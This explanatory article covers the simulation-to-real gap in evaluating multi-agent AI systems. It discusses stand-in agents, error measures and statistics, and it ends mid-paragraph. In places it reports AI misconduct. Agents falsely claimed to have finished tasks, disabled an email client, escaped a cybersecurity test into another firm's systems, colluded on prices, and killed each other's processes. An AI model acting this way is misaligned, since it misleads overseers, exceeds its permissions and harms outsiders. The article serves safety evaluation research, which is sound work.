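# When simulated agents fail to predict real ones: the simulation-to-real gap in multi-agent AI safety evaluation

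## Simulated agents, production agents and what one is used to predict

In AI safety evaluation, the simulation-to-real gap is the difference between a quantity measured in a simulation and the same quantity measured in the real setting. The quantity is often an incident rate, the share of runs, decisions or conversations in which a defined unsafe behaviour occurs, such as leaking a customer's records. The gap is especially worrying when several AI agents work together, because testers usually replace some of the agents, the people they serve, or the files and websites they act on with cheaper versions. A simulation may miss a danger, or it may show one that the real agents would never produce.

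A language-model agent is a language model (a neural network that learned to continue text) pursuing a task over many steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, describes these steps as a loop in which the model plans, acts through a tool such as a web browser, observes the result, and plans again. The model only produces text, so a surrounding program has to turn that text into actions and feed the results back. An earlier guide by some of the same people, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), calls this program scaffolding. The scaffolding supplies the model's prompts, tools, memory and links to other agents.

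A production agent is a deployed language-model agent with a particular model version, prompts, tools, memory and counterparts. According to the 2025 guide, anyone who rewords the prompt or adds a tool is, in effect, testing a different agent. A stand-in is anything that replaces a production agent or a real user in a test.

Two or more agents form a multi-agent system when they can affect what each other does or knows, whether through messages or just a shared folder. The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted for the 2026 report said that few organisations were deliberately connecting agents in mid-2026. The main exception was coding tools, in which a lead agent starts worker agents and gives them parts of the job. But agents also encounter each other through shared documents and calendars, and consumers' agents have begun to appear as customers. Evaluators therefore often have few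 production records from which to predict how a group of agents will behave.

### Safe agents, unsafe group

Testing each agent separately is not enough, although it would be much easier. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) gives an example with a shop's records. One agent can match customer numbers to names, another can match them to purchases, and a third holds insurance claims. Each answers truthfully and reveals nothing sensitive on its own. But someone who questions all three learns that John has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test and has no diagnosed heart condition, and can infer that he is probably worried about his heart.

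The test used 119 scenarios, some with harmful inferences and some with harmless ones. When the defending agents only reasoned step by step before answering, an attacking model obtained the sensitive fact in more than 60% of the harmful cases. When the defenders pooled their records of past questions and any one of them could veto an answer, they blocked 86–90% of the sensitive questions. The researchers gave the attacker a correct plan in advance, so the 60% figure is closer to a ceiling for that set-up than to a forecast of real leaks. The attack works because no single agent sees enough to notice the harm, and this mechanism does not depend on the exact figure.

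*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, proposes tracing a failure to its source by removing the interaction between agents and checking whether the failure persists. If it persists largely unchanged, the system inherited it from a component. If it becomes rarer or milder, interaction amplified it, and if it disappears, the combination created it. John's case is of the last kind. An experiment in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) is less clear-cut. A strong model in the coding tool Claude Code accepted a forged record in 1 of 180 runs when it read the files itself, and in 75 of 180 when it delegated the reading to a cheaper model. The cheaper model, reading alone, accepted the forgery 136 times. Testing only the strong model would have missed the danger, and testing only the cheaper one would have overstated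 it.

### Why testers simulate

An agent's next action depends on everything that has happened before it, including messages from other agents. Reid and colleagues conclude in the 2025 guide that single prompts cannot reveal how a group behaves and that testers have to run the group over time. Doing this live is slow and expensive. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) notes that simulated users let developers test without gathering extensive data from real ones. A simulation also lets testers restore the starting conditions, change one thing and run it again. Individual runs will still differ because language models choose their words partly at random, but with enough repeats testers can compare how often an outcome occurs under each condition.

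Rare events are harder to test for. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 independent runs, then 10,000 runs have only about a 63% chance of showing it, and a tester who wants a 95% chance needs roughly 30,000. Few live trials could include that many. The 2025 guide recommends provoking rare failures instead, by breaking a tool, cutting a communication channel or inserting a malfunctioning agent. This is a good way to find failures, but it gives much less information about how often they would occur unprovoked.

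Then there is harm to outsiders. A live test of whether agents leak medical records leaks medical records.

### Replacing the world: robots

Roboticists ran into the gap decades earlier. Testing every candidate program on a physical robot took too long, so researchers used simulators instead. Rodney Brooks warned in 1992 that it was "a near certainty" that programs which worked well on simulated robots would fail completely on real ones. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested how far careful simulation could prevent this, using a two-wheeled robot 5.8 centimetres across. They evolved small neural networks to steer it, keeping the better performers over many generations, in three versions of a simulator: one without noise, one with the noise they had measured on the real robot, and one with double that noise. They then loaded the networks onto the robot and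 scored, out of ten, how closely its behaviour matched the simulation.

For avoiding obstacles, the average marks were 6.2 without noise, 8 with realistic noise and 6.8 with double noise. For seeking a light, they were 5.6, 7.8 and 5.4. The researchers assigned the marks subjectively and tested only five networks per condition, so the individual failures are more instructive than the averages. One network from the noiseless simulator toured the arena by turning exactly ninety degrees every time. The real robot never turned exactly ninety degrees, and it hit objects on its blind side. Making a simulator harsher than reality does not make its predictions conservative either. A network from the double-noise simulator reached the light only because random jolts kept pushing its two sensors over a threshold together. On the quieter real robot, it jittered from side to side and barely advanced.

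The pessimism of 1992 has not held up in general. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) reports successful transfer for walking robots and for racing drones that beat human champions, although deformable materials and contact between objects remain difficult. It also distinguishes the difference between a simulator and the real world from the difference in performance between them, which is basically one score subtracted from another. A robust program can do equally well in both even when the simulator is visibly wrong. An evaluator needs the difference in performance to be small, and a realistic-looking simulator is neither necessary nor sufficient for that.

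Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, argue that developers of language-model agents are rediscovering the roboticists' problem. In their main example, switching the instructions in tool-use tests from English to Chinese raises GPT-5's error rate from 13.5% to 28.5%, and that of Qwen3-Next-80B, an open model, from 5.5% to 46.5%. Often the model understands the request and picks the right tool, but copies Chinese words into a field where the software expects English. Qwen3-Next-80B therefore looks safer to deploy when tested in English, but makes more errors than GPT-5 for Chinese speakers.

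### Replacing the agents: Overcooked

In those cases the tester replaced the environment, but a tester can also leave the environment unchanged and replace only the other participants in it.

Programs trained against copies of themselves have beaten human experts at Go and StarCraft, but those wins don't show that copies can stand in for people in cooperative tasks. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* that an opponent's mistake only helps a program in a contest, whereas a mistake by either player hurts both when they share a score. In their example, a program chooses a branch where the pair can score 8 points because it expects its partner to make the best move. The partner makes a different move, and the pair scores 1, the worst possible result.

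They built a simplified version of Overcooked to test this, a video game in which two cooks fill pots with onions and serve the soup. Agents trained with copies of themselves scored very well with those copies. Paired with a program that imitated recorded human play, they did far worse than agents trained with a human model. One of the self-trained agents had learned to use only the top pot in a kitchen with two, so it stood waiting for soup there while its partner filled the other. Others walked only one way round a ring-shaped kitchen and kept colliding with partners coming the opposite way.

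The researchers then recruited 60 people. The agents that had trained with a human model beat the self-trained ones in three of five kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two, a weaker advantage than in simulation. The researchers suspect this is because people adapt. A person learns within minutes to step out of an inflexible partner's way, which the imitation human could not do. Testing the self-trained agents with copies of themselves had thus made them look too good, while testing them with the imitation human had exaggerated their disadvantage. A later paper, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), reports separate scores for newer training methods with other trained agents, with imitation humans and with 73 real people.

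The distinction between the two substitutions matters to an evaluator because they need different fixes. More realistic files and tools will not correct a stand-in that is too polite, and a perfect copy of a colleague will not make up for a test mail server that never fails. The two are easy to confuse because, from one agent's standpoint, every other agent is part of the environment. Carroll and colleagues' training method, for example, treated the human model's moves as part of the game's mechanics.

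### A ladder of substitutes

The available substitutes range from those that need little compute to those that closely resemble real agents. Equations and scripted agents need the least compute, and their actions follow fixed rules or probabilities that the researcher wrote. Because they don't use a language model, a tester can run enormous numbers of encounters and replay any of them exactly. However, they leave out language and any behaviour that the researcher did not think to write down. Robot simulators mostly represent people this way, as figures with preset paths and a few basic reactions, and Aljalbout and colleagues note that a program may learn to exploit the simulator's false assumptions.

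A tester can prompt a language model to play a user, colleague, rival or attacker. This restores language to the simulation and avoids the need to recruit people, but it loses much of the awkwardness of real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 real people on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. The simulated users created an "easy mode" that inflated the agents' success rates, and they gave uniformly positive feedback where real people expressed dissatisfaction.

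At the next level, the tester runs the production models themselves in an artificial environment, such as a mock database or a second model that narrates what happens next. This puts no real accounts or money at risk, and the tester can set the environment to any state. In the 2025 guide, Reid and colleagues list what such tests tend to leave out, including the full range of tools, messy inputs and the long periods over which agents adjust to one another. They add that the more detailed an artificial environment becomes, the harder it is to match to one particular deployment. Wang and Mannby write, "A prompt describing an environment is not an environment". They ran some of their experiments in a world that existed only as text in the prompt, and others with unmodified commercial products searching actual files on disk.

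Production models with real tools in a closed environment come closer still. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) gave six agents their own virtual machines, email accounts, lasting memory and the ability to run commands, and connected them to Discord, a chat service. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to break them. One agent, under pressure to keep a secret and lacking a tool to delete an email, disabled its email client. Others reported finishing tasks that they had not finished. Much of what happened was more mundane, such as scheduled jobs failing to start and agents needing human help to set up their email. A simulated office in which email always works would not have revealed any of this.

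Such a test keeps most of the harm away from outsiders, but it isn't always fully closed. These agents had working email, and in July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test into another company's systems. Testing with experts also leaves out ordinary users. The eleven case studies show that failures are possible when twenty experts look for them, but they don't measure how often failures would happen in an office where nobody is looking for them.

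Monitored live use, at the top, simulates nothing and so has none of simulation's advantages. Any harm is real, testers cannot rerun the same week with one thing changed, and they have to wait for rare failures to occur. They usually start with a limited pilot, which still differs from full deployment. The 2025 guide warns that the closer human supervision in a pilot can mask coordination failures that appear once supervision is reduced.

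The ladder is a simplification, because the agents and the world can each be more or less real in the same test.

| Test | Agents under test | Whom they deal with | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues, simulated partner | The trained game agents | An imitation of human play | The game itself |
| Patil and colleagues | Current models in invented roles | An attacking model with a ready-made plan | Synthetic tables |
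| Wang and Mannby, commercial products | Unmodified Claude Code and Codex | The products' own worker agents | Real files with fictional contents |
| Shapira and colleagues | Agents with lasting memory and broad permissions | Twenty researchers and one another | Real email, chat and virtual machines |

An evaluator who goes straight from role-playing models in an invented office to a live pilot changes the agents and the environment at the same time. If the incident rate then doubles, the evaluator cannot tell whether the role-playing models were too well behaved or the invented office was too orderly. Yang and colleagues recommend varying one feature of a system at a time where possible, and reporting which features changed together where it is not. Here, the evaluator could first put the production agents in the invented office, and then give them real tools.

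## Stating a prediction and measuring how far it misses

To make a prediction about production that could turn out wrong, an evaluator has to name the behaviour, the unit counted and the production setting. A report that a group of agents "was safe in simulation" includes none of these. Suppose an insurer plans to handle claims with teams of ten agents that share a folder and a chat channel. The evaluator might predict that, with the September model version and the live mail system, an agent will send a customer's record to the wrong person in at most 2% of its shifts.

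The choice of unit can greatly change the result. If one of fifty agents leaks a record, the rate is 2% per agent, but if those agents worked in five teams, the rate is 20% per team.

A prediction can concern a rate, as here, or only a direction of change ("adding a checking agent will reduce leaks"), a ranking ("model A will leak less often than model B") or a possibility ("an outsider can talk an agent into leaking"). A simulation that exaggerates every rate tenfold may still get directions and rankings right. One confirmed case is enough to establish a possibility, at least in the setting where it occurred, but no number of uneventful runs can rule it out. Taken literally, "safe" means that harm is impossible, which no test can establish, so the evaluator has to show instead that the rate of harm is below some tolerance.

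The test in *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the system's failure rate is at or above the tolerance, and certifies the system only if the data make that assumption implausible. The evaluator should also fix in advance how large a miss would discredit the simulation. Otherwise a pilot too small to detect most differences will look like a confirmation when it finds "no significant difference". *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses equivalence tests for this purpose, which require the difference to lie within a stated margin, along with a null test that compares two samples of the same model. The insurer could do a similar null test by running the simulation twice and measuring how far the results differ by chance.

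### The gap and its four parts

Liu and colleagues define the gap as the simulated value minus the real value of one metric:

G(π) = ψₛ(π) − ψᵣ(π)

Here π is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing what to do, and ψ is the metric, computed once in simulation (s) and once in the real setting (r). A positive gap means that the simulation overstated the danger if the metric is an incident rate, or the agent's performance if the metric is the share of tasks completed. The formula uses the same policy in both settings, so if an insurer updates its model between the simulation and the pilot, the result combines the gap with the effect of the update. The formula comes from *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025), which also recommends comparing differences between gaps with the spread across repeated runs.

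Liu and colleagues trace the gap to the elements of a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions. At each step, the agent observes part of the world's state and acts. The world then moves to a new state with certain probabilities, and a reward measures how good the result was.

- **Observation gap:** the agent reads something different. Simulated claims arrive as tidy English, while real ones contain typos, other languages and faulty speech transcripts.
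- **Action gap:** the agent has different options. A test may offer a few distinct tools, where production offers many that overlap or have nearly the same name.
- **Transition gap:** the same action has different consequences. Real software times out or returns half the data.
- **Reward gap:** the score leaves out something that matters in production, such as delay or fees. For an agent whose training is over, this is mainly a fault in the evaluator's scoring rule.

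The division helps testers find a cause because they can disturb one element and leave the others alone. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) does this with tool-using agents, for instance by returning a timeout or a rate-limit error after the model's first tool call. But the elements can overlap. The benchmark classifies misleading tool names under reward, although an agent reads them as text. The four effects also need not add up to the whole gap, because a garbled message and a missing "ask again" tool may each be harmless alone but cause a failure together.

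### Other agents belong to the transition function

None of the four elements is called "other agents", but the mathematics gives them a place. Suppose the agent under test takes action a in state s, while the other agents take actions b. The rules of the world then give P(s′ | s, a, b), the probability that the next state is s′. The agent under test doesn't choose b. To find the dynamics it faces, weight each possible b by the probability π(b | s) that the others choose it, and add up the results:

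P₁(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) × P(s′ | s, a, b)

For example, a claims agent forwards a forged invoice to a checking agent. If the checker approves it, the bank's software pays 95% of the time and times out otherwise. If the checker rejects it, the software pays nothing. With a production checker that approves 40% of such forgeries, forwarding one leads to a payment with probability 0.40 × 0.95 = 38%. With a stand-in that approves 10%, the probability drops to 9.5%, although the bank's software is the same.

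This is a standard step, which *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) describes as absorbing the opponents' behaviour into the environment. *Adapting to Changes in Agent Behavior via Finite-Depth Policy Sensitivity* (2026) also separates the physical dynamics, which stay fixed, from the transitions that one agent experiences, which change with the other agent's policy. For an evaluator, this means that a simulated agent that behaves differently from the real one is as much a fault in the simulated environment as a simulated mail server that never fails.

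The formula also sets a demanding standard for stand-ins, because it averages separately in each state. Suppose a real checker approves 40% of invoices overall, including nearly every small one and almost no large ones. A stand-in that approves 40% of invoices regardless of size would match that overall rate, but an agent that learns to split large payments into small ones would get much further in production than in the test. With language-model agents, the state has to include whatever the other agents remember or have in their prompts, since the same request can get a different answer after a long conversation.

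The policies being averaged must also stay fixed. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that each agent's transition function depends on the other players' policies, "which are often changing". When they change between episodes, according to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), the usual guarantees for single-agent learning fail because the modelling assumption is wrong, which better programming can't fix. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) adds that deploying an agent can itself cause the change, as other agents adapt to it. If fraudsters learn what the insurer's agents will accept and change their claims accordingly, even a perfect copy of last month's claimants will be out of date.

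### Choosing an error measure

The difference in percentage points between the predicted and real rates is easy to convert into a number of incidents. An insurer that expects leaks in 12% of 10,000 shifts and gets them in 2% has prepared for 1,000 leaks that never happen. At low rates, the difference can be small even when the prediction is wrong by a large factor. A simulated rate of 0.01% and a real rate of 0.1% differ by only 0.09 points, yet the insurer will face ten times as many leaks as it expected.

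A ratio shows this and is usually more informative for rare failures, but it is also unstable for them. In a small pilot, a second real incident halves the ratio of simulated to real, and with no real incidents the ratio is undefined.

Both measures can conceal errors that cancel. Suppose the simulation puts leaks at 4% on routine claims and 20% on difficult ones, while the real rates are 10% and 14%. With equal numbers of each, both averages are 12% and the gap is zero. But if nine in ten production claims are routine, the simulation predicts 5.6% and the insurer's actual rate is 10.4%. Simulated users have produced errors in opposite directions on harder and easier tasks. Reporting the error by difficulty group reveals this, but each group has fewer runs and therefore wider intervals.

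An evaluator who only has to choose between systems can use rank correlation, which is 1 if the systems rank in the same order in simulation and reality, −1 if the order is reversed, and near 0 if the orders are unrelated. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a similar coefficient for robots, and warn that a simulator with a value near zero offers little guidance. Liu and colleagues report tool-use error rates for five models in several languages. If the English results are treated as the simulation, their rank correlation is 0.2 with the Chinese results, 0.5 with the Hindi and 0.2 with the Igbo, so the English test is a poor way to choose a model for any of those users. Five models is a small sample, however, and with only three, even a useless simulation would get the order right one time in six. Rank correlation can also be perfect when every predicted rate is wrong by a factor of ten.

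Finally, an evaluator can compare whole patterns of behaviour, such as how often agents finish the task, ask for help, refuse or leak. One simple measure is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the simulated and real shares of each behaviour. If agents leak in 2% of both simulated and real claims, but finish 90% of simulated claims and ask for help with 8%, and finish 60% of real claims and ask for help with 38%, the distance is 30 percentage points.

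In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) show that similar total shifts can come from different changes. They gave eight copies of a model private briefs about dividing a budget, let them talk in pairs for 30 rounds, and compared their answers to an unrelated personality questionnaire before and after. The copies that talked shifted more than copies that had the same briefs but didn't talk, by 0.917 points in a scenario about community grants and 0.912 in one about retraining workers. But the grants discussion raised extraversion and neuroticism scores, while the retraining discussion lowered agreeableness and openness scores.

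Pattern measures can also understate a dangerous change. If leaks triple from 1% to 3%, the distance may move by only two points, while a harmless change in how often agents ask for help can move it much more. For a safety claim, these measures work better as a check on the incident rate than as a replacement for it.

### A worked example

Suppose the insurer's simulation produced leaks in 24 of 200 runs, and a pilot with production agents produced one leak in 50. The simulated rate is 12% and the pilot rate is 2%, so the gap is +10 percentage points and the ratio is 6. Some of this difference could be due to chance.

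A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true rate 95% of the time over many repetitions. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends the Wilson interval for a single yes-or-no rate with 15 to 100 cases. It found that the bootstrap, a popular alternative that resamples the data, was overconfident nearly everywhere. The Wilson interval is 8.2–17.2% for the simulation and 0.4–10.5% for the pilot.

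The two intervals overlap, but this doesn't settle whether the rates differ. An interval for the difference, built from the two Wilson intervals, runs from 0.7 to 15.5 percentage points, so the simulation probably overstated the danger, though perhaps by very little. The ratio of the rates is less certain. A standard approximation puts it between about 0.8 and 43, a range that includes equal rates. The two calculations disagree on whether the rates could be equal because they use different approximations, and no approximation is reliable with a single incident. These data don't support a claim that the simulated rate was six times too high.

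The insurer could narrow the interval for the difference by running the same claims in both settings, which removes some of the variation between easy and hard claims. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends such paired comparisons wherever practical. If two sets of scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of their difference. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that pairing and averaging over repeated answers together let controlled experiments detect differences several times smaller than they otherwise could. Pairing helps with rare incidents only to the extent that they occur on the same claims in both settings.

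### When fifty runs are worth nine

These intervals assume that the 50 pilot runs are independent. They may not be, because the agents worked in five teams of ten and read the same folder. If one agent posts a customer's record there, its teammates may all forward it.

The usual correction divides the number of runs by a design factor, where m is the size of each group and r is the correlation between two members of the same group:

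effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

With n = 50, m = 10 and r = 0.5, the design factor is 5.5 and the effective sample is about 9. Arawjo's software does not report any statistics for fewer than 15 cases. Keeping the observed 2% but using this smaller effective sample widens the pilot's interval to 0.1–32%. The interval for the gap becomes −21 to +16 points, so the insurer can no longer tell whether the simulation overstated or understated the danger. Even this gap interval is optimistic, because it treats all 200 simulated runs as independent.

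Evidence on whether 0.5 is a reasonable value for r varies a lot with what the researchers measured. Zheng and colleagues found correlations between −0.079 and 0.129 in their questionnaire data. They conclude that each interacting population is one replicate, however many agents it contains. That is a safe rule for counting evidence, but their figures give a design factor of at most 1.91, which makes eight agents worth about four independent ones. Their result also doesn't isolate the effect of conversation well, because copies that wrote alone for just as long showed about three-quarters of the extra shift, and the remaining difference could be chance.

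At the other extreme, in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) let up to 30 small language models read one another's answers and revise their own. Measured by the diversity of their answers, the 30 models were equivalent to about 1.8 independent agents on maths problems and 1.2 on multiple-choice questions. On one multiple-choice set, the models' agreement was 0.97 before they communicated. Copies of one model answering the same question can therefore be nearly redundant even if they never communicate. Miller found a similar problem with related questions on a reading test with several questions per passage, where the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

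| Correlation r within each team | Effective pilot runs | 95% interval after 1 leak in 50 | 95% upper limit after no leaks in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.4–10.5% | 5.8% |
| 0.129 (the highest that Zheng and colleagues measured) | 23 | 0.2–17.5% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 9 | 0.1–32% | 28% |

The insurer can't learn r from this pilot. With only one leak, the standard estimate of the correlation is zero whatever its true value, because a single leak can't show whether leaks cluster within teams. The insurer would have to take a value from earlier data or report the result for several values. Adding agents to each team wouldn't help much. With r = 0.5, five teams can never give more information than ten independent runs, however large the teams are, whereas 25 teams of two would give as much as 33. An evaluator with a budget for 50 agents should usually divide them into more teams.

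### What zero incidents can exclude

If the pilot had produced no leaks, the insurer could have put an upper limit on the leak rate but could not have concluded that it was 0%. If the true rate is p, the probability of no leaks in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of roughly 3/n. Fifty clean runs exclude rates above about 5.8%, and 200 exclude rates above 1.5%. The last column of the table shows how correlation between runs raises the limit. The limit applies only to the setting that produced the runs, so 3,000 clean simulated runs put no limit on the production rate until the evaluator has some estimate of the gap between simulation and production.

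### Do measurement errors compound?

So far we have assumed that the counts are correct. In practice, someone has to decide which transcripts contain a leak, often another language model, called a judge, and it can make mistakes. The test claims may also be unrepresentative, and the simulated users unrealistic. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) argues that these errors multiply. It gives each stage a validity between 0 and 1: V₁ for how closely the tasks match the intended ones, V₂ for how well simulated outcomes agree with real ones, and V₃ for how well the judge agrees with an independent reference. The validity of the whole evaluation is then at most V₁ × V₂ × V₃. If the stages lose 30%, 20% and 25% of the valid signal, at most 42% remains.

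Caban calls this a conceptual bound, not a proved theorem, and the paper doesn't compute the product for any of the benchmarks it examines. V₃ is undefined for most of them because a fixed rule scores the answers and there is no second rater. Such a rule can be consistent and still wrong. For example, a check for the word "Paris" will always pass an agent that answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is."

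A more basic difficulty is that Caban defines the three factors but gives no separate way to measure the validity of the whole, so no experiment could show that it exceeds the product. For predictions of a rate, however, the idea is testable on paper. Feng and colleagues give the relation between the true rate and the rate that a judge reports:

judged rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true rate

TPR is the share of real incidents that the judge flags, and FPR is the share of harmless runs that it flags by mistake. Suppose that the real leak rate is 5%:

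| Simulated leak rate | Judge's errors | Reported rate | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Misses half the leaks | 1.25% | The errors multiply |
| 10% | Flags 5% of harmless runs | 14.5% | The errors nearly add |
| 10% | Misses half the leaks | 5% | The errors cancel |

So multiplication is only one of several possibilities, and Caban's bound doesn't hold for rates in general. In the last row, the errors of two bad instruments cancel, and the prediction is exactly right. A mismatch between simulated and real tasks may also leave the prediction accurate, if the agents leak equally often on both. Caban could fairly reply that an accidentally correct prediction isn't valid and that an evaluator shouldn't rely on cancellation, since the insurer in the last row will get a worse prediction if it improves its judge.

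If a judge has the same error rates in both settings, it follows from the equation that subtracting one judged rate from the other gives (TPR − FPR) times the true gap. A judge that catches 80% of leaks and wrongly flags 5% of harmless runs would turn a true gap of 10 points into 7.5, with the right sign. But real transcripts are usually messier than simulated ones, so the error rates may differ. Suppose the true rate is 2% in both settings and the judge catches 80% of leaks in both, but wrongly flags 1% of harmless simulated runs and 8% of harmless real ones. The judged rates would be 2.6% and 9.4%, a gap of almost seven points when the true gap is zero.

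Standard errors from independent sources add in squares, so errors of 3 and 4 points combine to 5, and the largest source contributes most. Evaluators often leave out a source. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that ignoring the choice of judge model and the wording of its prompt made standard errors 53–70% too small in applications to safety and political ideology. Collecting more data makes the false confidence worse, because the confidence interval shrinks around a value that still depends on one judge and one prompt. Asking the same judge again helps little. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an item by one model gave as much information as one to two independent ratings.

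High agreement between the judge and human raters doesn't rule out spurious findings either. Arawjo found that, for ratings on a five-point scale, the risk was highest at agreement scores of 0.80–0.90, which researchers commonly call almost perfect. For yes-or-no labels, higher agreement reduced the risk but never removed it. Arawjo recommends having people label a random sample of the transcripts, then using it to estimate the judge's bias and correct the results. To measure a simulation-to-real gap, the insurer would need such a sample from each setting, since the judge may make different mistakes on real transcripts than on simulated ones.

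## Choosing stand-ins: scripted rules or language models in a role

An accurate count of leaks will still mislead the insurer if the agents in its simulation behave differently from those in production. The insurer can replace each missing counterpart with a script or a language model prompted to play the part, but either can distort the measured incident rate.

### What a script settles in advance

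Suppose the insurer tests its claims agent against a scripted repair garage, which sends invoices and answers questions from a fixed list. The garage can do only what its script allows. If it can only send, correct or withdraw an invoice, the test will show no leaks that start with instructions hidden in an attachment. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of three to eight language-model agents competed to sell goods, and when they had a private channel they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. A scripted seller that outputs only a price could not have done that. A short list of actions can also inflate a measured failure rate. A scripted supervisor that can only approve or reject a payment will let through some doubtful payments that a real supervisor would have held up to ask for more information.

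Scripts usually search messages for a keyword or a number. A scripted garage that searches for policy numbers will miss a sentence revealing that the customer is ill, so it never asks the follow-up question that would draw out the rest. It will also miss "I have already sent this to your manager" and repeat its request, which gives the claims agent another chance to make a mistake.

A scripted colleague complies with every request unless its script includes refusals. If production agents sometimes refuse to forward medical records, a test using a script without refusals will overestimate how far a leaked record spreads. Refusals can also distort a test that uses language models. A model asked to play a fraudster may decline or play the role half-heartedly, which makes the claims agent look safer than it is.

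A script's inability to adapt its persuasion or be persuaded can also bias a test in either direction. A scripted fraudster tells the same story however the claims agent answers, whereas a real one would try another story after the first failed, so the test will show less fraud than production would. If a scripted checker approves everything under £500, a claims agent that spots a forged £400 invoice cannot persuade it to refuse payment, so the test will show more fraud than production would.

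A scripted garage without memory treats the tenth request like the first. It can't combine Monday's answer with Thursday's to work out who the customer is, which hides the kind of leak that exposed John's heart worries. It also can't become more careful after an agent deceives it, which makes repeated deception look easier than it would be in reality.

The last thing scripted rules leave out is the reaction to being exploited. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) paired a language-model seller with a rule that raised its price one step after a period with a sale and lowered it one step after a period without one. From the third period on, the model posted the same price as the rule. Tied sellers split the customers, so each tie counted as a sale and the rule kept raising its price. By period 21, both sellers had reached the highest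 price allowed. In this single run, the rule never undercut the model, though a human rival would have had 20 chances to do so.

Scripted agents may also be too passive. Anthropic gave three copies of a model the same software to convert, each into a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they killed each other's processes and disabled each other's accounts. Scripted co-workers that only kept converting would not have escalated this way, nor would they have reached a truce, as Claude Mythos 5 did in 98% of its 120 runs.

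### Rules and language models in the same world

Scripted rules and language models can look nearly interchangeable in direct comparisons. In *SOCIOVERSE2*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) took ten classical agent-based models, which are simulations where many individuals following simple rules produce a pattern such as a traffic jam or a spreading rumour. They let language models make the individuals' decisions instead, with the same information and permitted actions. They scored each run by how closely its outcomes matched the average of ten rule-based runs, with 1 for a perfect match. The rule-based runs themselves scored 0.911 on average, because chance makes them differ from one another. The three language models scored between 0.885 and 0.900.

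This agreement is due in large part to the design. A model that can only answer "move" or "stay" has no opportunity to persuade anyone or refuse a request. The result suggests that a language model can replace a rule in a narrow task, but it doesn't follow that a rule can replace a language-model agent with an email account. Even with such limited actions, the models clearly failed to match the rules in a tournament of fixed strategies for the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. The rule-based runs in that tournament were almost identical, so any deviation counted against the models.

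Zhang and colleagues also gave the models richer information in one of the ten simulations, Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Its residents belong to two groups and move house when too few of their neighbours are from their own group, and mild preferences are enough to divide the whole town. When the language models were given only the numbers that the rule uses, every resident was satisfied by step 12. When they were given a description of the neighbourhood, along with moving costs and patience as factors, the town took until step 18 to reach the same segregated state. An evaluator would notice this difference if the test stopped at step 15, but not by comparing only the final states.

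Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, put one language-model resident into Schelling's segregation model. It judged whether its neighbours were similar from sentences such as "Sky is beautiful" and "Fire is beautiful", while every other resident used the ordinary rule. The share of satisfied residents over 60 steps did not change detectably. A detectable change was unlikely, because one resident's satisfaction moves the share by only 0.3 percentage points in a town of about 320, and the researchers only required confidence intervals no wider than ten points.

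Their preliminary checks are more useful to an evaluator. A model with 0.8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) always gave the wrong answer when it had to sort the sentence about the sky, and one with 2 billion got stuck when it had three neighbours to sort. Models with 4 and 9 billion parameters passed every check. A language-model stand-in may therefore fail at a task that one line of code does perfectly, and an evaluator could mistake that failure for a safety incident. Twenty simulations also took much longer with the one language-model resident (8,917 seconds) than with rules alone (about 2 seconds).

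The similarity ends once agents can talk. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which 20 agents build industry and weapons, attack their neighbours, and draw on a shared biosphere for up to 40 turns. If the biosphere runs out, everybody loses. The rule-based agents had fixed preferences for what to build and when to attack, which the researchers drew at random for each run. GPT-5 mini chose the other agents' actions each turn. In different runs, the researchers let these agents see their neighbours' holdings, let them announce their next attack, told them they were allowed to lie, or showed them how honest each neighbour had been.

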